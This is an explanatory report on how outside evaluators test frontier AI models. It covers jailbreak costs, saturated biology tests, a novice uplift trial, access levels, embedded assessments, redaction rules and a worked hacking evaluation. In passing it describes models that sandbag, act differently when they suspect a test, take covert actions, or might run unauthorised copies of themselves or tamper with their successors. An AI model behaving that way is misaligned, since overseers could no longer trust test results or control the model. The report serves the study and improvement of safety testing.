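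Reporting only that the attacks succeeded would have hidden most of this variation. The dollar figures still depend on the attacker, and these are for someone who already has FAR.AI's tools and makes little effort to learn from what works. On some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

An evaluator who finds no successful attack can still estimate a lower limit on the cost of one. Suppose a team tries 3,000 attacks at $5 each and none works. If one attack in 1,000 succeeded on average, the chance of 3,000 failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The success rate is therefore probably below one in 1,000, and an attacker choosing attacks in the same way should expect to spend at least $5,000 to succeed. An attacker with a better way of choosing them might spend far less.

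Hours and dollars leave out much of what someone needs to know to judge a jailbreak, so a good report would cover all of the following:

| Measure | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | Time to find the weakness, and time to reuse it | Only the first attacker has to find it |
| Attempts | Requests sent, and how many the developer's monitoring flagged | A real attacker might lose the account |
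| Cost | Queries and computing, with the cost of building any tools listed separately | It shows who could afford the attack |
| Generality | The share of harmful requests the attack works on, by subject | A weapon takes many answers, not one |
| Surviving ability | Score under attack ÷ score of the helpful-only model | Some attacks make the answers worse |

Evaluators can easily overlook how much ability a model keeps under attack, because a model that has stopped refusing looks dangerous even if its answers are wrong. If the helpful-only version scores 80% on a set of harmful questions and the product scores 40% under attack, the attack has preserved only half of the ability. The institute's universal jailbreaks preserved nearly all of the model's ability, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

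Whoever commissions the exercise should set the attack budget in advance, based on the reference adversary. If the budget is, say, 40 expert hours and $20,000 of queries, the team reports either how much effort it took to find the first universal jailbreak or that it found none within those limits. The team can then spend the same budget on the previous version of the product, or on a competitor's, to see whether the product's safeguards are better. If the team finds no jailbreak, it still shouldn't describe the product as secure, because real attackers won't stop when the budget runs out.

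### Biology tests that nearly every strong model passes

A test is saturated when strong models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies and found that most of the public multiple-choice ones had saturated quickly. One main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions on which expert virologists scored 22.1% in their own specialities. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored 58% on an updated version.

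Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. Experts write the questions in technical terms, while an amateur may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Somebody who wants to make a weapon also needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, which written tests barely cover. Once every new model scores high, developers can no longer use these tests to rule out danger, even though they haven't shown that the model is dangerous.

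Anthropic reached this point in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. These include classifiers that block help with weapons and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these protections, and said it might relax them if it concluded that the model fell below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing the protections because it expected later models to be more likely to cross that threshold.

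OpenAI made a similar decision two months later in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The company treated its new agent as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could push a model past it even if no single one looked important. OpenAI then did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model.

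The agent's test scores could have supported either decision. It beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. Every other model OpenAI compared it with did too, including the much older GPT-4o, so that threshold is too low to identify a dangerous model. The agent found and corrected errors in laboratory protocols better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%.

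Web access can also inflate scores, because a model may find the answers online. OpenAI previously reported that o3 scored 43% on the protocol test, just above the median expert. The score fell when the company removed more of the cases where the model had found answers online.

More than a year later, the evidence on known weapons was still inconclusive. Anthropic had decided to treat scores above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. In its detailed results, Anthropic concludes that the model "may cross" the threshold for helping people with a basic technical background. In the summary of the same document, it judges that the model does have this ability, and someone who reads only the summary could easily miss that this judgment is a precaution.

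Developers have a lot of discretion in how they interpret results from a saturated test. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated targets instead of people.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

An uplift trial measures more directly what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. Everyone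 got four hours of training in using AI beforehand.

Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, without protocols, on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. There was no significant difference on any individual task either, though the difference for growing cells was close to significant, at 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without.

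Many of these novices had access to models that the developers were treating as possibly dangerous. Claude Opus 4 was available throughout, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were much too high, and so was the predicted benefit of AI. This is good evidence that high scores on written tests overstated how much the models of the time could help a beginner.

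But the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. At the top of the confidence interval, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. Because so few people succeeded, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success about 64% of the time. After the trial, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

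Evidence from the AI Security Institute is less reassuring. The odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used AI as for people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9, presumably 95%). This fits with Hong and colleagues' results if models can help more easily with planning than with physical work. The institute also says that novices in its laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they used the model more, a pattern that Hong and colleagues looked for in cell culture and didn't find. The institute has published few details of its laboratory studies, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

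A null result with novices in 2025 also does not show that a model released in 2026 is safe. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems have since reduced these errors. Newer models may also need less skilful prompting. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model diagnose a problem.

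The trial is even less informative about skilled users, because Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Seven experts who tried a helpful-only version of OpenAI's agent at the company's request thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Someone with more experience might notice those errors and get much more out of the same model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

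The trial may also have made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and the researchers had broken the work into separate tasks, so no participant had to plan or finance the whole project.

### Better tests

Harder tasks are the obvious remedy for saturation, but models may soon saturate those too. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in December 2026, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network that the AI Security Institute had built for hacking tests. A high score on that test is more worrying than one on a biology quiz, because breaking into a realistic network is close to the harm itself. Saturation causes overshoot only when people treat passing an easy proxy test as proof of the full ability.

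Harder biology tests should therefore resemble the whole job more closely, with long tasks and physical work where possible. Evaluators can also learn more by measuring partial progress. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a success rate around 6.6%, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. By counting the steps each person completes, evaluators could detect a smaller benefit with fewer people, provided that getting further makes eventual success more likely.

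Every test also needs a comparison group. For models, this can be an older model, as in the fine-tuning tests above. For people, the best comparison is usually a similar group without AI. Anthropic's planning exercise for Mythos 5.1 had five teams develop a defence against an engineered crop disease, two with plant-disease specialists and three with general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialist teams from the generalist ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise. But all five teams used the model, so the exercise can't show how well the generalists would have done without it.

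Setting thresholds in advance stops a developer from changing them after seeing the score, but a threshold also has to be meaningful. Ho and Berg point out that in a trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic put the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people using the internet. Those people scored 25%, which implies a threshold of 125%, and Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores. A test can also be a poor proxy for dangerous capability, whatever the threshold. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past gene-synthesis companies' screening, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the DNA would work.

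A more useful plan would set two score thresholds. The developer would treat a model that scores below the lower one as safe on this point, and a model that scores above the upper one as dangerous. For scores in between, the plan should specify temporary safeguards and a further test that would settle whether the model is dangerous. If every recent model scores above the upper threshold and some are clearly harmless, the developer should replace the test.

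### Whether to act on "cannot rule out"

The main argument for adding safeguards before the danger is certain is that wrongly leaving them out could be much worse than wrongly adding them. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, acknowledged that the company couldn't be sure its agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised the decision as a model for other developers. Ho and Berg considered the evidence that AI could help amateurs make bioweapons weak, but still thought Anthropic was largely justified.

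A rough calculation shows how little probability this argument needs:

- Break-even chance of an attack = yearly cost of safeguards ÷ (damage from an attack × share of attacks prevented)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safeguards cost $100 million a year in lost use and staff time, an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, and the safeguards would prevent half of such attacks. The safeguards are then worth having if the chance of an attack is above 0.02%, or one in 5,000, a year. No existing test could show that the chance is lower than that.

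Waiting for better evidence is also slow. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A company that waited for this kind of evidence would always be using results from an older model to decide about a newer one. Acting early also lets a company develop and refine its protections before it needs them, as Anthropic wanted to do.

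The first objection is that safeguards can get in the way of legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers may sometimes block harmless requests, and Fable 5.1, the general-use version of Mythos 5.1, has wider restrictions on biology research that could also be misused. The benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because an attacker whom one company turns away can try another, and FAR.AI's results suggest that some companies' safeguards are very cheap to break. If the safeguards in the calculation prevented only 5% of attacks, the break-even chance would rise tenfold, to one in 500.

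A deeper objection is that test results barely affect the decision under this reasoning. If the possible damage is large enough, the calculation favours safeguards for any model that the tests can't clear, and saturated tests can't clear any strong model. The developer could skip the tests and reach the same decision. It also has less reason to improve them. Anthropic notes that once it has the relevant protections in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold.

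Developers don't always apply the "cannot rule out" rule to higher thresholds, either. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 did not cross its higher threshold, which covers help with novel weapons. It relied heavily on a few experts. Of the three chemists whose ratings it describes, two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it a score of zero. A company that always followed the rule would have had to treat this threshold as crossed too. Anthropic did apply extra biology safeguards because of the model's advanced abilities, which is a reasonable compromise, but it based the decision on expert judgement rather than a rule.

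The precaution is easiest to defend when the safeguards have minor downsides and the developer can remove them, as with classifiers that block a narrow range of requests. It is a weaker reason to withhold a model from everyone, because the downsides are much greater and the same argument would apply to every later model. In either case, the developer should publish what evidence would change its mind. When Anthropic announced the protections for Claude Opus 4, it said it might lift them but didn't name a test result that would lead it to do so.

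## Getting the access in practice

Only the developer can switch off a closed model's filters, let outsiders fine-tune it or let them test it before release. Outside evaluators have mostly had to accept what companies offered, which was often a few days of queries shortly before launch. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they had a week at most. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation all lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests.

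When time is short, outsiders may never test the version that customers will use. In April 2026, OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

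Some evaluators have had much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. That four competitors did this for the same outsider at the same time shows that it is practical.

### Why evaluators want more and developers hesitate

Evaluators want deeper access partly because models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research lists Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models that have speculated in their reasoning about whether they were being tested. In the o3 experiment described earlier, inserting such remarks cut covert actions from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reading the reasoning doesn't catch every case. Anthropic has used a tool that translates a model's activations into text, and 16% of the translations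 showed signs that the model suspected a test, although it never wrote this down.

An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can't tell whether it behaves well in general or only when its input suggests it is being watched. This is mainly a problem for tests of behaviour. If a model hides an ability, fine-tuning it on good demonstrations usually reveals the ability, so people who test dangerous capabilities probably need fine-tuning access more urgently than access to activations.

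Evaluators also want access earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier. A model that a company uses internally could run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with its successor months before any release. The damage would also depend on the company's monitoring, which outsiders can't judge by querying the model.

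Besides the risks of theft and leaks already described, developers worry about the staff time needed to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors. A long evaluation can also delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, adds that internal teams know their own systems best, so outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it.

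Theft of the model's weights is the easiest risk to prevent, because the weights can stay on the company's servers. Leaks of methods for getting past the safeguards are harder to prevent, because evaluators still know the methods after they leave. Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions that are routine in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of what each visitor opened, and access only to what each person's role requires. To save staff time, they suggest a single liaison and standard terms that spare both sides from negotiating from scratch each time. These measures cost money, but companies that can afford to train leading models can afford them.

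### Three access levels and the European code

Companies can choose to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define this precisely, so Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
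|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, with a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, checkpoints and filters on or off | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, statements about internal results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds unscreened fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling controls and the filters' responses | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
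| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, full logits, a custom loss and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports with transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

The code mentions three standards that could count as appropriate: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. The 20 business days come from the code, which gives that as long enough for most evaluations. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most five, so their access fell short of even AL1.

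Parts of this mapping are open to dispute. The code most clearly requires companies to share models with few safeguards, along with the models' reasoning, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are similar. That is reasonable, but a company's lawyers could read the text differently. Apollo Research notes that the code also lists activations, gradients and logits as part of adequate access, where appropriate, but it lists them for a company's own evaluators.

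The suggested uses are hard to apply in practice because a developer has to choose the access level before the evaluation, but may not know how large the jump in capability is until evaluators have tested the model. They also depend little on who the adversary is. A minor update to an open-weight model would get AL1, which excludes fine-tuning, although anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it. It would be safer to base the access level on the reference adversary and use AL1 as a minimum.

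Charnock and colleagues think leading companies can provide AL2 access today. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities to ordinary customers in the past, so it would be hard to argue that vetted evaluators can't have them.

### Where the other proposals differ

The AEF-1 standard, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations instead of graded levels. It calls for enough access to assess whatever property the evaluators are testing, and recommends fine-tuning access when users can fine-tune the model. This rule works well for assessing what ordinary users and fine-tuning customers could do, but it doesn't cover someone who steals the weights of a closed model and can then fine-tune it even if no customer can. Developers and evaluators may also disagree about how much access is enough.

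Apollo Research asks for more access in a proposal written with AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing. The proposal's minimum for tests of loss of control includes raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and intermediate activations. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators fine-tuning only from AL2 and full access to activations only at AL3. If a company has a way to make its model less aware of being tested, Apollo Research wants outsiders to have an equivalent. More generally, it wants outsiders to get the same kinds of access as the company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. The fixed minimum is important because, if parity were the only rule, a company could give outsiders less access by testing its own models superficially.

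Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company. They define four assurance levels by how much an auditor has to take on trust. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and gets more access, from model internals to records of how the company uses its computing power and interviews with staff. They describe the first level as the peak of current practice and want the most advanced companies to reach the second soon. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important, but Brundage and colleagues don't think the top two levels are feasible yet.

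They also address problems that better access to a model can't solve. They want standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before staff can move between an auditor and a company it audited, because a company might shop around for a lenient auditor. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stopped being true, for example because the company had changed the model.

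### Promises and laws in the United States

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as an employee, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR in October. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes these commitments but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

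In the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed at the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A new Illinois law requires an independent audit of large developers every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company may release several models between audits, so the annual audits can't replace testing each model before release.

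On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors (outsiders who work inside the company) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table is based on the terms that OpenAI and the assessors announced.

| Assessor | What it examines | Unreleased models | Internals and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints | Neither is on the list of promised access |
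| Goodfire | How training runs are going, including the model's alignment | Models in training | Can analyse internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints from that run | Can sample checkpoints and run elicitation experiments |
| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | At least one | Raw reasoning, but no stated right to either |

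These arrangements do little to help evaluators find out whether a model could help build a weapon. They focus on alignment and safeguards, and none of the announced lists of access includes fine-tuning. METR's elicitation experiments might involve some fine-tuning, but their purpose is to find misaligned behaviour. An outside team that wants to fine-tune an OpenAI model on biology or hacking tasks would still need a separate agreement.

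In January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of how models compute their answers), can now look inside OpenAI's models. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

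Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI invited credible outsiders without being forced to, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, and doesn't mention the pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's.

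The gap is largest in contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

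By early December, Apollo Research and OpenAI were publicly disputing what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, his counterpart at OpenAI, said this mischaracterised the initial access and objected to an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo Research had earlier said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

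Narrow access can be enough to support a narrow claim, but Apollo Research set out to assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert OpenAI's controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Data from one part of one model's training bears mainly on the first claim, and only for that part. If OpenAI doesn't widen the access, Apollo Research should drop the other claims from its conclusions instead of giving a weak verdict on all four.

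### Who can remove findings from a report

Developers have good reasons to check a report before publication, since it may contain trade secrets or a working method for getting dangerous answers out of a product in use. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give software companies such a period, often 90 days. It needs a fixed end, because otherwise the company can delay publication indefinitely.

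Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluators may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless it can confirm the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. The restriction on staff conversations protects OpenAI from misunderstandings and office gossip, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's accurate account out of the report.

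Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to similar requests for redaction, but it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that an internal model deceived its users and that the released models didn't, the public report would include only the finding about the released models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, so somebody with authority over the company would know about the deception. Brundage and colleagues propose also sending full reports to regulators in some cases, which matters if the board and the public have different interests.

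A notice of redaction can help readers judge which reports to trust. Suppose outsiders assess 100 models and find a serious problem in 30, and companies remove 20 of those findings from the public reports. Readers see 90 seemingly clean reports, of which 20, or 22%, hide a problem. If every report had to state whether the company had removed anything, those 20 would carry a notice and readers could trust the other 70.

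The notice becomes less useful if companies also remove harmless trade secrets. If they did this in 35 of the 70 problem-free reports, 55 clean-looking reports would carry a notice, and only 36% of them would hide anything serious. Evaluators therefore need the right to state whether the missing material affected their conclusions. METR's report on the four companies states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. Transluce has negotiated a similar right, and will also list the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

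Outsiders can also check what a company removes from its own reports. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of its risk report with five passages missing from the public one. METR tries to mark where its conclusions draw on evidence that readers can't see. Readers still have to trust METR, but that is easier than trusting the company to judge its own omissions.

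### Testing a model without taking it away

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, since a private test is no longer useful if the developer trains its next model on the questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore argue that an arrangement has to protect the privacy of both sides. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) look for ways to secure remote evaluations that go deeper than black-box access. There are several options, and an evaluator may need more than one.

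**Running the evaluator's code on the developer's machines.** To provide the de facto white-box access described earlier, a developer can let the evaluator submit programs to an isolated server that holds the weights. Only approved results leave the server. Limiting the size of these results makes it very hard to steal the weights. At 10 megabytes a day, copying a model the size of Kimi K3, which is 1.4 terabytes, would take about 380 years. But a short description of a training method would fit in a few kilobytes, so someone also has to check what the results contain. This setup is the best option for fine-tuning tests, because evaluators can change their approach after each failure. They still have to trust the developer not to read the test questions.

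**Secure rooms.** Evaluators visit the company and read documents, code and transcripts on its computers. Their own devices have no wireless connection, and staff can escort them and review their notes before they leave. A room suits access that is hard to provide through software, including conversations with the people who trained the model. OpenAI's programme uses a secure on-site environment, and Transluce can bring some of its own tools and tests. But the company can usually see what evaluators search for, and evaluators who depend on its computers may not be able to run everything they want.

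A **secure enclave** is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data and programs hidden even from the machine's owner. It lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. The two sides first agree on the test program. The chip then produces a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded, and each side checks that it matches the agreed program. Once both confirm the match, the developer releases the key to the encrypted weights and the evaluator releases the key to the encrypted questions. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and only the agreed result, such as a score, comes out.

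Enclaves suit a fixed test with valuable private questions. They are less suited to elicitation, because an evaluator who sees only a score can't read the transcripts to find out why the model failed. If the enclave also released the transcripts, the developer might insist on checking them first and would see the questions. Charnock and colleagues add that both sides still have to be online at the same time, and that such tools need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large computations. Zero-knowledge proofs, which could show mathematically that a particular model produced a result without revealing its weights, also need to become more efficient before companies can use them this way.

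**Having the developer run the outside evaluator's tests** takes the least effort and exposes the least of the model. The evaluator sends the tasks and instructions, and the developer returns the answers. This works for rerunning an established test on a slightly changed model, such as the final version just before release. However, the developer sees every question and could run the wrong version of the model or leave out failed attempts. The evaluator can reduce these risks by using new questions each time, asking for complete transcripts, and repeating a random sample of the tests in person.

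Developer-run tests also tend to underestimate what a model can do, because a company has little reason to go through dozens of rounds of elicitation for somebody else's test. A low score from such a test is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability than the same score from evaluators who could work on the model themselves.

An outsider can also examine the sensitive material and publish only a verdict. Apollo Research proposes this for reviews of how companies train their models. One specialist group could review several companies, which would be cheaper than each company building its own team. The public would see almost none of the evidence, so the verdict's value would depend on the group's independence and competence.

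### When access isn't evidence

A signed access agreement is very weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous. A company with a dangerous model may be as willing to sign one as a company with a harmless model, especially if the company decides what the evaluators can look at. Faisal reports that OpenAI has argued the industry can keep itself safe by hosting outside organisations, but hosting them provides evidence only once they have tested something and reported what they found.

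Evaluators with deep access can still run a weak test. They could have the full weights and try only ten prompts, or spend four months reading documents irrelevant to the claim they are testing. A report should therefore list the access evaluators had and state what they did with it: how many people worked for how long, which versions they tested, and whether they fine-tuned them.

Companies could also measure how often their embedded evaluators find problems by planting a hidden ability or behaviour in some checkpoints, as the red team did in the sandbagging game, without telling the evaluators which ones. If the evaluators found nine out of ten planted problems, a clean report on the real model would be fairly reassuring. If they found two, the company would know they needed more access, more time or better tools. The detection rate would be approximate, because planted problems may be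 easier or harder to find than real ones, but outsiders currently have almost no way to estimate it.

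## A worked case, from the choice of access to the report

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron and wants to know whether it would make serious hacking much easier. The company plans to sell access to Heron as a hosted service that doesn't offer fine-tuning, and may publish the weights later. It hires an outside team to test Heron for both kinds of release. Heron, the team, and all their scores, costs and error rates are invented.

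The team should plan both tests before the hosted launch, because it may have very little time afterwards. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### The plan

| | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reference adversary | Two people with ordinary professional hacking skills, a few paid accounts and a working jailbreak | A well-funded group with machine-learning engineers, which may share its modified version |
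| Access | Queries to a helpful-only version with the filters off, and its full reasoning | Full weights |
| Tokens | Up to 100 million per attempt | The same |
| Fine-tuning | None | Up to $500,000 of computing, using public examples and automatically graded practice tasks |
| Controls | Wren, an older model of similar size | Wren, plus control tasks |
| Positive result | A score of 40% or more | A score of 30% or more |

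The team has 400 hacking tasks that would each take an experienced professional about a day. This is a large set. For comparison, AISI has reported results on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators use two to five tasks to get to know the model, 70–80% to improve their prompts and settings, and the rest only for the final score. Heron's team uses 5, 295 and 100 tasks for these. Before it gets the model, the team also writes its plan, including the thresholds, and drafts its report.

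A task counts as solved if any of five attempts works, because a hacker can usually tell when an attack has succeeded. Allowing five attempts can raise a score a lot. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Wren therefore gets five attempts too.

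The token limit has to reflect what the adversary could afford. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest successful run on AISI's hardest simulated network took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Two criminals with paid accounts could spend that much on one target. If an attempt with Heron costs $20 on average, the 500 attempts on the final tasks cost $10,000.

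The team's advisers think the hosted model would be dangerous if it could solve half of all tasks like these. The threshold is lower because 100 tasks give only an estimate. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, Canada's innovation ministry, recommends giving almost every result a confidence interval, the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with different but similar questions. By the usual formula, a model that solves 40 of 100 tasks has a 95% interval of about 31% to 50%, so at 40% the team can no longer comfortably rule out a true score of 50%.

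The threshold for open weights is 30% because the company can't recall them, and the team expects two more years of better software and training methods to raise the score.

### Testing the hosted service

The team asks to fine-tune Heron on a few correct solutions, in case the model is sandbagging. The company refuses because customers won't be able to fine-tune it. That is a good reason to leave fine-tuning out of the adversary's budget, but it doesn't address the team's concern.

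After choosing its settings on the 295 tuning tasks, the team runs both models on the final 100.

| Version and tokens per attempt | Heron | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Public product, 2.5 million | 3% | 2% |
| Helpful-only, 2.5 million | 8% | 3% |
| Helpful-only, 25 million | 17% | 5% |
| Helpful-only, 50 million | 20% | 6% |
| Helpful-only, 100 million | 21% | 6% |
| Helpful-only, 100 million, with a second team's improvements | 22% | 7% |

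An evaluator who tested only the public product would have reported 3%, which is a fair measure of what someone without a jailbreak can do but far too low for this adversary. Testing the helpful-only version with a limit of 2.5 million tokens would also have given too low a figure, because the score more than doubled at 25 million.

The last doubling of tokens and the second team each added one point. The plan allowed the team to stop when each added less than two points, so the last row supports a verdict. Heron's 22% has an interval of about 15% to 31%, and the result is negative.

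Wren's 7% suggests that a large token budget and good software don't let just any model solve these tasks. If Wren had also scored 20%, the team would have looked for an accidental hint or a shortcut in the tasks.

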